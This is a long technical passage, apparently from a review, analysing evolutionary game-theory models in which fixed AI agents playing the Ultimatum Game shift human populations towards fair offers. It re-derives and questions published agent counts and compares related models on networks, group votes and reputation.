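The agent works against a lenient newcomer in a strict group. When i people are lenient, they can copy any of the 100 − i strict people or the agent, so the chance of losing a lenient person divided by the chance of gaining one is (101 − i)/(100 − i). The probability that leniency spreads to the whole group is then 0.0019. Adding one agent to the 100 human receivers makes a strict newcomer 100 times as likely to take over as a lenient one, when the two would otherwise be equally likely.

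With M_R agents, the advantage is C(99 + M_R, M_R). This is the same role-model factor as for proposers, but here no monetary loss offsets it.

| AI receivers | Strictness takes over | Leniency takes over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.0019 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.0001 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.000004 | 171,700 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹³ |

Song and colleagues' published figures for β = 0.1 agree with this arithmetic. Their 0.2 matches the 0.193 above. Their 0.32 matches one AI proposer's effect in LH, where a fair offer takes over with probability 0.315, compared with 0.049 without the agent. Their 0.16 matches one AI receiver's effect in LL, where strictness takes over with probability 0.155 instead of 0.006. The largest figure, 0.32, is weak evidence that AI proposers have much effect, because every receiver in LH is already strict and a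 proposer who switches to the fair offer gains 0.5 with or without an agent to copy. In LL, where the unfair population spends most of its time, one AI proposer raises the fair offer's probability of taking over only to 0.045.

Having agents that people can copy also changes what a fixation probability means. The figure of 0.193 is the chance that one attempt succeeds before strictness dies out among the people. After a failure, someone can copy the agent and start again. As Nakajima and Masuda point out, a strategy shared by all the fixed players therefore always takes over eventually, whatever the payoffs. Song's calculation leaves out these fresh starts because it lets a new strategy appear only through rare random switches. For a group with even one agent, it is more useful to ask how long the change takes.

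While every offer is fair, the expected number of lenient people falls by a constant fraction, about M_R / (2(N + M_R)), each time people make an average of one decision each. With one agent, half of the lenient people have turned strict after about 140 decisions per person. With 10 agents this takes about 15 decisions per person, and with 50 about 4. A single agent eventually turns everyone strict, but a real group might never make enough decisions for that to happen.

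The outcome changes if some agents are lenient. Braha and de Aguiar show that with one committed voter for each of two opinions, every possible split is equally likely in the long run. A group of 100 people with one strict and one lenient agent would therefore be as likely to contain 3 strict people as 50 or 97. Its share of strict people would be above the break-even share about 55% of the time. More generally, the average share of strict people equals the strict agents' share of all the agents. With nine lenient agents and one strict one, an average of only 10% of people would be strict, even if every offer were fair. Many language models accept nearly any offer, so a mix of strict and lenient agents may well be more realistic than strict agents alone.

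Braha and de Aguiar also prove that committed voters are mathematically equivalent to mutation, the random appearance of new types in a biological population. A strict agent acts as a steady source of strictness, much like the biased new strategies that Akdeniz and van Veelen criticised in earlier models. Their objection has less force here, because someone has actually put the agents in the population. But the result then depends heavily on whether people copy the agents.

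The drift is also easy to disturb when selection is strong. Suppose one human proposer in 100 keeps making low offers. Strictness then lowers a receiver's payoff by only 0.001, but at β = 100 this affects copying as much as a loss of 0.1 would at β = 1. It favours leniency by a factor of about 20,000, which outweighs one agent's factor of 100 in favour of strictness. Three agents would restore the advantage of strictness. Similarly, in Gale and colleagues' model, receivers' strictness can survive if people respond smoothly to payoff differences, but not if everyone switches at once to whatever earns slightly more.

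### Why AI receivers move both roles

When the population starts from LL with 40 strict AI receivers and β = 1, the AI agents make up 29% of receivers, so a low offer still earns more than a fair one. Human receivers lose 0.1 by turning strict, but at this β the loss barely affects whom they copy. A lenient person who meets a strict role model copies it with probability 0.475 instead of 0.5. Strictness spreads because the 40 strict role models are always present. Once 23 people have turned strict, after an average of about two decisions each, the strict share of receivers passes the break-even point and fair offers earn more than low ones. As human proposers adopt fair offers, receivers lose less by being strict, so strictness spreads more easily.

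This route doesn't work at β = 100. A lenient receiver who compares payoffs with a strict one copies it with probability 0.00005, so the human receivers stay lenient and the strict share stays at 29%. The agents then have to make low offers unprofitable almost by themselves, which takes close to 80 of them. Once they do, human proposers turn fair first. Strict receivers then no longer earn less than lenient ones, and human receivers drift towards strictness because they still have strict receivers to copy. On either route, a human proposer has to make the first fair offer without copying anyone, since AI receivers make no offers to copy.

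AI proposers do not start this sequence. Under weak selection, they can lead human proposers to make fair offers. Human receivers then lose nothing by being strict, but they have no strict agents to copy, so their strictness drifts at random. Whenever too few of them are strict, low offers earn more again, and only the AI proposers' example is left to keep human proposers fair. Under strong selection, AI proposers fail to bring about even fair offers. AI receivers can bring about both fair offers and the strictness among human receivers that keeps offers fair.

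### Does the pull come from inequity aversion?

Song and colleagues attribute strict agents' success to inequity aversion, citing Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, but they leave this aversion out of their payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt explain several puzzling experiments by supposing that some people care about equity as well as money. The 44.4%, the cost of strictness and the 0.193 all follow from money and copying alone.

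Adding the preference would change the model a great deal. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, a player who gets less than the other values the outcome at their own money minus α times the gap between them. A receiver who accepts 0.1 while the proposer keeps 0.9 values the outcome at 0.1 − 0.8α. Rejecting leaves both with nothing and is worth 0, so any receiver with α above 0.125 is better off rejecting. The typical human estimates quoted earlier, 0.6 to 1.0, are far above that threshold.

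If every receiver had α = 0.6 and players compared these adjusted payoffs when deciding whom to copy, being strict in LL would raise a receiver's payoff by 0.38, whereas it now lowers it by 0.1. A strict newcomer would take over with probability 0.32 at β = 1, compared with 0.000005 in Song's model, and proposers would then earn more by making fair offers. The population would leave the unfair state without any AI agents. Inequity aversion strong enough to explain human rejections would therefore remove most of the problem that the AI receivers are meant to solve.

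Proposers don't need such an aversion to be affected. A proposer who cares only about money will offer 0.5 when more than 44.4% of receivers are strict, whether those receivers are people or AI agents. This fits Fehr and Schmidt's argument that whether fair-minded or selfish people determine the outcome depends on the economic setting.

Gale and colleagues doubt that a taste for fairness should be the starting point. They suggest that anger at a small offer may be a learned reflex, and that people call "fair" whatever their group has settled on. They cite a laboratory bargaining game in which two players each claimed a share of a sum. The experimenters steered groups towards different outcomes by giving them different early experience. Afterwards, the claim participants called fair was close to the one their own group had settled on. If AI receivers changed how people bargain, people's ideas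 of fairness might change too, but Song's model has no variable for those ideas.

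## Counting the agents needed and checking the count

Proposers earn more by making fair offers when receivers are strict and reject low ones, and receivers lose nothing by being strict when offers are fair. The number of AI agents needed therefore depends on how the two roles change together. Song and colleagues model both roles in a single chain of four states and count how many agents it takes before the population spends nearly all its time in HH, the state with fair offers and strict receivers.

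### Joining the two roles

In the HL state, every offer is fair and every receiver is lenient. Eventually someone switches strategy at random, and that person is equally likely to be a proposer or a receiver. A proposer's low offer then spreads to all proposers with the fixation probability for HL to LL, while a receiver's strictness spreads to all receivers with the fixation probability for HL to HH. The chance of each move is therefore half the matching fixation probability. HH and LL differ in both roles, so the population can only get from one to the other through HL or LH.

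The long-run shares are the ones at which each state gains population time as fast as it loses it. For HL, with x for a state's share, this means

x(HL) × [ρ(HL→HH) + ρ(HL→LL)] = x(HH) × ρ(HH→HL) + x(LL) × ρ(LL→HL).

The other states have equations of the same form, and the four shares add up to 1. Here are the fixation probabilities with one AI receiver, no AI proposers and β = 0.1:

| Change | ρ | ρ of the reverse change |
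|---|---|---|
| HL to HH: receivers turn strict, offers fair | 0.193 | 0.0019 |
| HL to LL: offers fall, receivers lenient | 0.039 | 0.0008 |
| LL to LH: receivers turn strict, offers low | 0.155 | 0.0042 |
| LH to HH: offers rise, receivers strict | 0.049 | 0.0003 |

Solving the equations gives 97.6% for HH, 1.3% for LH, 0.8% for HL and 0.2% for LL. Without the agent, the figures were 32% for HH and 56% for LL.

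These are shares of time over an unlimited run, so 97.6% is neither the proportion of people who are fair nor the chance that a given group becomes fair by some date. A population could take longer to first reach HH than any human institution has lasted, and still have a long-run share near 100% because it would take even longer to leave.

### The reported counts

Song and colleagues report that one AI receiver is enough to make both human groups fully fair at β = 0.1, and the shares above support this. They say that any small number of agents is enough for β up to 1, but that about 58 AI receivers are needed at β = 100. AI proposers are less effective: under weak selection they make human proposers fair but human receivers only partly strict, and at β = 100 they change neither group.

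The paper describes one AI proposer at β = 0.1 as leaving the population in HL. The equations give a more even split of 46% HH, 36% HL and 17% LL. With 14 AI proposers at β = 1, the split is 39% HH, 39% HL and 22% LL. The HH and HL shares are equal because strictness drifts at random without AI receivers.

For mixed groups at β = 100, Song and colleagues report a linear trade-off between the number of AI proposers (M_P) and AI receivers (M_R), M_P + M_R = 58. By this rule, 38 AI proposers and 20 AI receivers would have the same effect as 58 AI receivers. Taken literally, the rule also implies that 58 AI proposers would succeed alone, which contradicts the paper's finding that proposers alone fail at this β.

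### What the 88% describes

To test whether the results depend on the payoffs, Song and colleagues tried all 777,924 combinations of 0 to 100 agents in each role in steps of 5, high offers from 0.4 to 0.6 and low offers from 0.1 to 0.3, both in steps of 0.01, and four values of β. In about 88% of the combinations, HH had a share of nearly 1. LL dominated in about 10%.

The 88% is a proportion of the chosen settings. It would be the probability that AI agents make a population fair only if all these settings were equally likely in the world, and nobody has measured β for people playing this game. Half of the combinations have β of 1 or less, and 20 out of every 21 of those have at least five AI receivers, which is more than enough. These easy cases make up 48% of the grid. A grid with more values of β above 10, or with at most 20 agents in each role, would give a lower figure.

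Averaged over the grid, the share of HH climbs from about 0.3 to nearly 1 as the number of AI receivers rises from 0 to 100, but only from about 0.85 to 0.95 as the number of AI proposers rises over the same range. Most of the combinations behind the starting value of 0.85 include many AI receivers, so it doesn't show that people are fair without AI proposers.

Raising h made HH less common on average, as raising l did. A higher fair offer costs proposers more, so more receivers have to be strict before it earns proposers more than a low offer. With l at 0.1 and all human receivers lenient, the break-even number of AI receivers is 50 when h is 0.4, 80 when h is 0.5 and 125 when h is 0.6. At β = 100 and h = 0.6, even 100 AI receivers and 100 AI proposers leave the population in LL.

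### Recalculating the 58

The counts from here on come from re-solving Song and colleagues' equations, not from their paper. The calculation uses logarithms because the probabilities at β = 100 are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to handle reliably.

Take β = 100, no AI proposers and more than about 50 AI receivers. Nearly all movement between LL and HH then passes through HL, so the long-run shares depend on two comparisons. Between LL and HL, money favours the low offer by a factor of exp(99d), where

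d = 9000 / (100 + M_R) − 50.

This is β times the extra amount that a low offer earns when every human receiver is lenient. Between HL and HH, the only influence is the role-model factor C(99 + M_R, M_R), which favours HH. Dividing one by the other gives

share of LL / share of HH = exp(99d) / C(99 + M_R, M_R).

| AI receivers | 99d | Logarithm of C(99 + M_R, M_R) | LL share divided by HH share |
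|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 689.2 | 100.7 | 10²⁵⁶ |
| 70 | 291.2 | 111.9 | 10⁷⁸ |
| 75 | 141.4 | 116.1 | 10¹¹ |
| 76 | 112.5 | 117.0 | 0.011 |
| 80 | 0 | 120.2 | 10⁻⁵² |

The population switches from LL to HH at 76 agents, where it spends about 99% of the time in HH. With 58 agents, it is practically always in LL. The switch happens slightly below the break-even number of 80 because strict role models make HH so hard to leave that the population can stay there even when low offers are still slightly more profitable.

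The paper's figure of 58 may come from a numerical overflow. Standard double-precision arithmetic can hold exp(x) only up to x of about 709.8. With 57 AI receivers, 99d is 725.2, which is too large, and with 58 it is 689.2, which fits. A program that multiplied the ratios in the fixation formula directly would get infinity at 57 agents, and therefore a probability of exactly zero for leaving LL. At 58 it would get a tiny positive probability, so LL would no longer look inescapable.

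The exact match suggests this happened but doesn't prove it. Overflow also doesn't explain the straight trade-off line. With 20 AI receivers, the same kind of program would first find a way out of LL at 31 AI proposers, but the reported line gives 38. A second numerical problem arises above 58. Double precision keeps about 16 digits, so the chances of leaving HH (about 10⁻⁴⁴) and LL (about 10⁻²⁹⁹) are both lost to rounding when the program subtracts them from 1. HH and LL then both look permanent, and a routine that solves for the shares could return either state or a mixture. Determining what went wrong would require the original code.

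If the error affected the whole grid, the 88% is also too high. The break-even number of AI receivers averages about 62 across the grid's values of h and l. Allowing for a slightly earlier switch, LL should dominate in roughly 55% of the combinations with β = 100. That is about 14% of the entire grid, more than the 10% reported for all four values of β together.

### Counts at weaker selection

At β = 10 receivers turn strict first, while offers are still low. The population therefore leaves LL through LH and falls back from HH through HL. The strict role models help on both journeys, and the ratio of the shares becomes approximately

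share of LL / share of HH = exp(99) / C(99 + M_R, M_R)².

When we include the smaller factors this formula leaves out, HH accounts for 3% of the time with 18 AI receivers, 57% with 19 and 98% with 20.

At β = 1, one AI receiver is not enough. One gives 22% HH and 77% LL, while two give 99.7% HH. Song and colleagues' claim that any small number is enough therefore does not hold for a single receiver.

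AI proposers do reduce the number of AI receivers needed, but by very different amounts at different strengths of selection. This table gives the smallest number of AI receivers with which HH has most of the time:

| AI proposers | AI receivers needed at β = 10 | AI receivers needed at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 76 |
| 20 | 15 | 75 |
| 50 | 11 | 73 |
| 100 | 8 | 72 |

At β = 10, AI proposers help by making it less costly to be strict. The synergy is real but inefficient, since adding 100 proposers reduces the number of AI receivers needed by only 11. At β = 100, it reduces that number by four. In the paper's example of 20 receivers and 38 proposers, the population stays in LL, whose share is more than 10²⁶⁶ times that of HH.

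### How rare the random switches must be

The four-state chain simplifies the full model, which has 101 × 101 possible mixtures when there are 100 people in each role, by keeping only the four corners. Veller and Hayward (2015) justify this for games with separate roles in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*. They prove that the full model's long-run shares approach those of the chain as random switches (mutations) become rarer.

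They also give a rule of thumb for how rare random switches of strategy must be. A newcomer's strategy takes up to about N rounds to take over or die out, and a second switch should be unlikely in that time. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, then with 100 people in each of two roles, each person may switch at random no more than about 2.5 times per million rounds. The rule can probably be looser for most games. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) uses a limit of 1/(N ln N), derived for a single population, which is about 0.002 for 100 people. Someone who tried a different offer once every hundred decisions would exceed both limits.

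The looser limit fails where a population can settle at a stable mixture of strategies, because the population may stay there long enough for more switches to occur. For strong selection in such cases, Veller and Hayward expect a limit that shrinks exponentially with population size, around 10⁻⁴⁵ for two groups of 100. Fixed agents create this kind of mixture. With 14 AI proposers at β = 1, human proposers stay near 28 fair and 72 unfair, which a chain of four uniform states cannot represent.

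### An unfair population with agents is never at rest

Veller and Hayward's proof also assumes that once nobody in a group uses a strategy, it stays unused until someone switches to it at random. This assumption fails when human receivers can copy a strict AI agent, because a lenient group can then start turning strict without any random switch.

In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, Cardillo and Masuda (2019) study a one-role model with the same copying rule. They show that once some players always cooperate, the state in which no ordinary player cooperates is no longer a resting point, so the population moves away from it. The size of the effect depends on the game and on the strength of selection, β. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is worthwhile only if enough others do it, the population tips into full cooperation at about 8 fixed cooperators per 100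 ordinary players when β = 1 and about 40 when β = 10. At β = 100, they found no tipping point in the range they studied. The ultimatum model has a similar feedback between strictness and fair offers, and the number of fixed agents it needs also rises with β.

How long the population needs to get away from LL follows from a formula by Nakajima and Masuda. It gives the exact average time for a group to go from no users of the agents' strategy to N users:

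t = Σⱼ qⱼ Σₖ 1 / (T⁺(k) × qₖ),

where j runs from 0 to N − 1, k runs from 0 to j, and qₖ is the product of the ratios T⁻/T⁺ from 1 to k, with q₀ = 1. The formula adds up the time spent at each number of users, including all the failed attempts.

With one AI receiver, β = 0.1 and low offers from everyone, the chance that a lenient person picks the agent and copies it is 1/101 × 0.4975, or about 0.005, at each decision by a human receiver. The new strictness then spreads to everyone with probability 0.155. Together, these probabilities imply an average of about 1,300 decisions, or 13 per person, before someone makes a copy that will spread to everyone. The spread takes longer. The strict share passes break-even after about 110 decisions per person, and everyone would be strict after about 400 if offers stayed low throughout.

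At β = 10 with one agent, an attempt succeeds with probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁴², and the average wait for a successful start is about 6 × 10⁴³ decisions. The population can leave LL in principle, but nobody will ever see it happen. In *Breaking co-existence*, Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) found similarly long waits in a model of opinions where large groups have more than proportional influence. With 100 people and a few fixed agents on one side, full agreement with the agents was the only possible end, but it could take around 10⁵⁰ generations.

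These figures depend heavily on group size. With ten human receivers, one AI receiver and the same β = 10, about one attempt in 1,400 succeeds, and a successful start takes about 57,000 decisions on average. That is too long for a laboratory session, but shorter than the wait in the larger group by a factor of 10³⁹. An experiment on ten people could therefore be a misleading guide to how the same proportion of agents would affect thousands.

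### How many agents work in a reasonable time

The strict share of receivers only has to pass the break-even point of 44.4% for fair offers to start paying. It doesn't have to reach 100% while offers are still low, as the four-state chain requires. While all offers are low, the number of strict people tends towards the level i at which gains and losses balance, i × exp(0.1β) = i + M_R, or

i = M_R / (exp(0.1β) − 1),

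up to a maximum of 100. If these people and the agents together make up more than 44.4% of receivers, copying carries the population past the break-even point without any unusual luck.

| β | AI receivers for HH to have most of the long-run time | AI receivers for copying to reach the break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 19 | 40 |
| 100 | 76 | 80 |

The gap between the columns matters little at β = 1. With two agents, a successful start comes after about 6,000 decisions, or 60 per person. The gap matters more at β = 10. With 20 agents, the number of strict people hovers around 12, and it has to reach 34 before fair offers earn more than low ones. It first gets there after about 6,500 decisions per person, and soon tends to fall back. With 40 agents, the number reaches the required level on its own. At β = 100, a gap of four agents makes a huge difference.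 With 76 agents, each new fair offer takes over with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁹, so a population that starts in LL will in practice stay there, although its long-run share of HH is 99%. With 80 agents, the probability is 0.01.

Anyone deciding how many agents to put in a real group should therefore use the second column. Even then, someone has to make the first fair offer, and an AI proposer would give people one to copy. This is a better reason to include an AI proposer than the trade-off of 58.

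The table also relies on the assumption that a role model's influence is proportional to how common its strategy is. Kitching and colleagues show that if small minorities have more than proportional influence, full agreement is unstable however many fixed agents there are, because people keep picking up the rare alternative. They cite experiments by Latané that found such influence. If it applies here, a few human receivers would be lenient at any time. Fair offers could still persist, but the population would never settle in HH as the chain defines it.

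## When each agent plays both roles, in groups or on networks

Colleagues who share a budget may propose a division one month and vote on a colleague's proposal the next. Song and colleagues exclude such cases by fixing everyone's role. In Santos and colleagues' model, players take both roles, and a group votes on each proposal instead of a single receiver deciding. Ten fixed agents in a population of 100 are enough to make most of the population fair in this model.

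### A proposer facing a group

One player offers a share p of the sum to the rest of the group, and each receiver accepts or rejects. If at least M of them accept, the proposer keeps 1 − p and the receivers divide p equally. Otherwise nobody gets anything. One lenient receiver is enough to pass a low offer when M = 1, while one strict receiver can block it when M equals the number of receivers. In theory, players who care only about money will make the lowest possible offer in both cases.

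Santos and colleagues tested the two extreme rules on 400 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 100 people in each of four treatments. No AI took part. Each person read the game's rules, passed a comprehension test, and stated an offer and the lowest offer they would accept. The researchers then grouped the answers at random and paid each participant $0.40 plus a bonus of up to $0.60, depending on the result.

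| Group size | Acceptances needed | Mean offer | Mean lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.279 | 0.179 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.328 | 0.218 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.265 | 0.202 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.354 | 0.234 |

People offered more when every receiver had to agree. The difference is clear in groups of ten. In groups of five, the paper reports p < 0.001, but its test statistic corresponds to p of about 0.005, which is still good evidence. Receivers' demands rose less, and in groups of ten the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.124).

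Proposers shifted their offers in the direction that would earn them more money, but not very far. If the lowest acceptable offers were normally distributed with the reported mean and spread, the highest average offer, 0.354, would satisfy all nine receivers only about 15% of the time, while an offer of 0.15 would almost always pass under the lenient rule. Even 0.354 was far from an equal split, since each of the nine receivers would get about 0.04 and the proposer would keep 0.65.

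Each participant answered once and saw nobody else's choices, so the experiment shows how people respond to a voting rule but not how fairness spreads. Santos and colleagues say that their model's predictions match the experiment. Offers rise with M in both, but nearly all of the model's players offer 0.1 until M reaches 8 or 9 in groups of ten, whereas people offered more than a quarter of the sum even at M = 1.

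### Ten fixed agents in a hundred

The model allows a high offer, h = 0.6, and a low offer, l = 0.1, and uses the three strategies described earlier: Pro-social (fair and strict), Generous (fair and lenient) and Asocial (unfair and lenient). Players form random groups of ten, and an offer needs M = 5 acceptances. The "fair" offer is again generous only compared with the low one, since it leaves the proposer 0.4 and gives each of the nine receivers 0.067. Some of the 100 players are fixed Pro-social agents. The others copy whole strategies by the same payoff-comparison rule as in Song's model, with β = 1, and switch strategies at random in 2% of updates.

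Santos and colleagues find that with ten of these agents, more than 80% of the population is Pro-social in the long run. That share includes the agents, so more than 70 of the other 90 players have become Pro-social.

To see why, leave out Generous players and random switching for a moment. Suppose i players are Pro-social, k of them fixed, and the rest are Asocial. If Asocial players earn D more, the chance of gaining a Pro-social player relative to the chance of losing one is

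i / (i − k) × exp(−βD).

The population is in balance when this equals 1, or when k = i × (1 − exp(−βD)). D is about 0.5 when almost everyone is Asocial, shrinks as Pro-social players become common enough to vote down low offers, and reaches zero when Pro-social players make up about 53% of the population. The table gives the total number of Pro-social players at each balance point.

| Fixed agents | Unfair resting point | Tipping point |
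|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 53 |
| 2 | 5 | 51 |
| 6 | 15 | 47 |
| 10 | 28 | 38 |
| 11 | none | none |

Copying moves the population to the resting point from anywhere below the tipping point, and towards full fairness from anywhere above it. Adding agents raises the resting point, because people always have someone Pro-social to copy. It also lowers the tipping point, because the agents' example makes up for some of the money that fairness still costs. At eleven agents the two points have merged and disappeared (a saddle-node bifurcation), so copying leads towards fairness from every starting point. In the full model, random switches add a few Pro-social players, so the points have already merged at ten agents, as Santos and colleagues report.

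These figures assume that everyone proposes once per round. In the paper's printed formulas, each player proposes in only one game out of ten, which would make the gain from low offers 0.05 instead of 0.5. With the smaller gain, random switching would limit the Asocial share to about 54% even if no group ever rejected a low offer. But Santos and colleagues report that almost everyone is Asocial when M is small, which matches the 92% share produced by the larger gain. Their results therefore seem to come from payoffs about ten times those in the printed formulas.

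### Why ten are enough

Santos and colleagues give two reasons: people have more Pro-social players to copy, and Asocial players are less likely to get their low offers accepted. At the start only the first applies. With ten Pro-social players in 100, fewer than one in a thousand random groups of nine receivers include the five Pro-social players needed to block a low offer. Rejections start to matter when about 30 players are Pro-social and groups vote down about one low offer in ten.

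A group vote can therefore weaken a strict minority as well as strengthen it. The same balance equation gives the number of fixed agents needed under different rules, with everything else unchanged:

| Who decides on an offer | Fixed agents needed in 100 |
|---|---|
| One receiver, no vote | 8 |
| Nine receivers, 1 must accept | 27 |
| Nine receivers, 5 must accept | 11 |
| Nine receivers, all 9 must accept | 1 or 2 |

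Only the strictest rule, under which every receiver in the group must accept an offer, magnifies rejections from the beginning. If one player in ten is strict, a group with this rule rejects 61% of low offers, while a single receiver rejects 10%. The rule that Santos and colleagues used for their agents requires a slightly larger number of agents than a game without votes.

Unlike in Song's model, a single act of copying also changes both the offer and the threshold. A person who copies a Pro-social player's fair offers also becomes strict about rejecting low ones, so low offers become less profitable as fair offers spread. Song's AI proposers cannot start this process. But linking the two habits also means that an Asocial player who becomes strict must give up the profit from making low offers as well, whereas Song's receivers give up only 0.1.

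The two effects nearly cancel. The next table compares linked and separate roles by the share of fixed agents needed for copying alone to move a population out of unfairness, with h = 0.5, l = 0.1 and no group vote. With linked roles, everyone plays each role once per round and chooses between the Pro-social and Asocial strategies. The figures for separate roles are the earlier counts of 5, 40 and 80 AI receivers, expressed as shares of all receivers.

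| β | Linked roles: share of players | Separate roles: share of receivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 27% | 29% |
| 100 | 45% | 44% |

The strength of selection, β, therefore explains most of the difference between ten agents and the much larger numbers in Song's model. Santos and colleagues set β to 1 and report similar results at 0.5 and 2, while Song and colleagues go up to 100. The separate-role model has no group vote and doesn't link offers to thresholds, but under moderate selection it also needs only about ten agents.

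Linking the roles still makes the agents' job simpler, because one kind of agent supplies an example of both habits.

### Which games have a tipping point

Researchers who study committed players, or "zealots", ask whether a small group gains influence gradually or needs a critical mass. Cardillo and Masuda compare the stag hunt with two other games in which players cooperate or defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a higher payoff. In hawk-dove, the best choice is the opposite of what most others are doing. Under the payoff-comparison rule in a population without a network, only the stag hunt has a critical mass, because cooperation there becomes more attractive as more players cooperate.

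The other two games lack this feedback. In the prisoner's dilemma, zealots win over a few people but don't start a cascade. In hawk-dove with strong selection, defectors exploit the zealots, and ordinary players cooperate less as the number of zealots rises.

The Ultimatum Game can resemble either the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma, depending on what the fixed agents do. When players choose between Pro-social and Asocial, each strategy earns more once it is common, as in the stag hunt. When they choose between Generous and Asocial, low offers earn an extra 0.4 per round however many people are Generous, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Pro-social agents can create a critical mass because they reject low offers, which Generous agents accept. In a population of 100 with β = 10, having 30 fixed Pro-social agents would lead everyone else to make fair offers, whereas 30 fixed Generous agents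 would on average keep fewer than one other person doing so.

The size of that critical mass is less certain than its existence. The stag hunt threshold quoted earlier for β = 10, 29% of the whole population, comes from Cardillo and Masuda's equations, but in their simulation of 10,000 players the jump came at about 15%. The simulated players compared earnings from only about ten random games each, and this noise probably weakened selection. The threshold also depends on the copying rule. When people copy others in proportion to their earnings, the paper's main text gives a critical mass of 30% in all three games, but a table in the appendix gives 6% for the stag hunt, 50% for the prisoner's dilemma and none for hawk-dove.

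A critical mass also appears in the Ultimatum Game when nobody is permanently fair. In *Probabilistic fair behaviors spark its boost in the Ultimatum Game*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simulated 1,000 players who could offer or demand any share. In each round, every player had a small probability ρ of offering and demanding exactly half, whatever they had done before. Others could then copy this behaviour if it earned well. When players started with random strategies, a ρ of 5% was always enough to make the whole population fair, and between 1% and 5% the result depended on luck. When players started out unfair, a ρ of about 10% was needed. Once the population was fair, a ρ of about 1% kept it that way.

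In their simplified equations, a resting point and a tipping point merge in the same way. For an equal split, the two points meet when 5ρ² − 5ρ + 1/4 = 0, which gives a ρ of about 5.3%. More modest norms need a lower ρ. The critical value is 1.4% for a norm of offering a quarter of the sum and 20% for a norm of offering everything. A ρ of 5% makes a different 5% of players fair in each round, so every player is fair some of the time. The percentages therefore don't show how many permanently fair agents would be needed. Zheng and colleagues mention early simulations with permanently fair players, but say only that these were very efficient.

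### What networks change

In the models so far, anyone can meet or copy anyone else. On a network, people deal only with their neighbours, and a few positions can have far more influence than the rest. In Zheng and colleagues' network, most players had few links and a few hubs had many. Fairness rose gradually with ρ instead of jumping, and was complete once ρ exceeded 2%. When only the best-connected player deliberately acted fairly, doing so in just over 20% of rounds was enough to make all 1,000 players fair.

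Cardillo and Masuda found that such networks can even create a critical mass in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation rose sharply once more than a quarter of players were zealots. In both studies a player's earnings are the total from all neighbours, so hubs can earn more, and be copied more, just because they play more games. When Cardillo and Masuda averaged earnings over neighbours instead, their results changed for hub-dominated networks but stayed much the same for more even ones. How well a hub spreads fairness may therefore depend on whether people judge success by total income or by income per deal.

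*Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) simulates people who weigh their neighbours' opinions as well as the payoffs of a social dilemma, a situation in which self-interest works against the group. Without committed cooperators, the network settled into separate clusters of cooperators and defectors. When the simulation began from the same conditions but with the 15 most central people committed to cooperation, everyone ended up cooperating. This is a single illustrative run, but it suggests that we can predict little from the number of agents on a network without knowing their positions.

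More agents are not always better. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, study the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game (also called hawk-dove), but not the Ultimatum Game. They place agents at random on a network. Some agents cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while others are neutral and give their neighbours nothing. In the basic model, people copy only other people, so the agents affect them only through payoffs and by occupying places in the network.

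In the paper's main example, each of 800 players has four neighbours, and the cost of cooperating is 29% of the benefit it gives. According to its formula, people cooperate 42% of the time without agents. Agents that reward cooperation raise this above 50% once they occupy 5% of places, and neutral agents do so at 17%. With rewarding agents, cooperation peaks at about 78% when they hold roughly 40% of places, then falls back towards 50% as their share grows. A moderate number of agents shields cooperators from defectors, but too many break up the clusters in which cooperators support one another and leave defectors with few cooperative neighbours to copy.

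This decline need not occur with strict agents in the Ultimatum Game. In the models without a network, every additional strict agent makes low offers less profitable, and people who can copy the agents do not need human neighbours to learn from. The result is more relevant if people refuse to imitate machines. The formula also holds only for very weak selection (β is 0.002 in the example), so it does not give the best number of agents when people respond strongly to earnings.

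Agents can also change the network itself. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public-goods game, in which each person can pay to benefit others. Bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%, and did better than the other bot strategies the researchers tried. The chance of gaining or losing partners gave selfish players a reason to change their behavior, and they would not have that reason in anonymous one-shot bargaining.

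### What reputations change

The models of Song and of Santos leave out reputation, although it is one of the more likely sources of human strictness. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) adds one fixed agent to a population of 100 simulated people who judge each other. They play the donation game, not the Ultimatum Game. In the donation game, one player decides whether to pay a cost to give another a larger benefit. A person's strategy can be to always help, never help, or help only those they consider good.

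People form private opinions of each other, so they can disagree about who is good. Someone who refuses to help a person they consider bad looks selfish to an observer who considers that person good. The observer may then refuse to help in turn, and soon nobody can tell selfishness from justified punishment. Without the agent, cooperation stays close to zero under three of the four rules for judging others that Pires and Santos tried. The exception is a rule under which observers consider only whether someone helped, not whom they helped.

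An agent that helps only people it considers good can raise cooperation under all four rules. Because it meets many people and judges them by how they behaved towards it, helping earns a higher payoff than refusing. Under most of the rules, people also begin to form different opinions of helpers and non-helpers. A small share of interactions with the agent has a large effect under two of the rules, but the other two need a much larger share, at which point cooperation rises abruptly.

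An agent that always helps leads to worse results than having no agent under two of the rules, and in most cases brings no improvement under the others. Because it also helps selfish people, it makes selfishness more profitable, as Generous agents do in the Ultimatum Game.

People in this model never copy the agent, so the result complements those of Song and Santos, where much of the agents' influence comes from imitation. The model also has only one agent, but it can take part in a large fraction of all interactions, as a widely used chatbot might. For a firm whose single system negotiates with thousands of people, the share of interactions would be a better measure of the system's reach than the number of separate agents.

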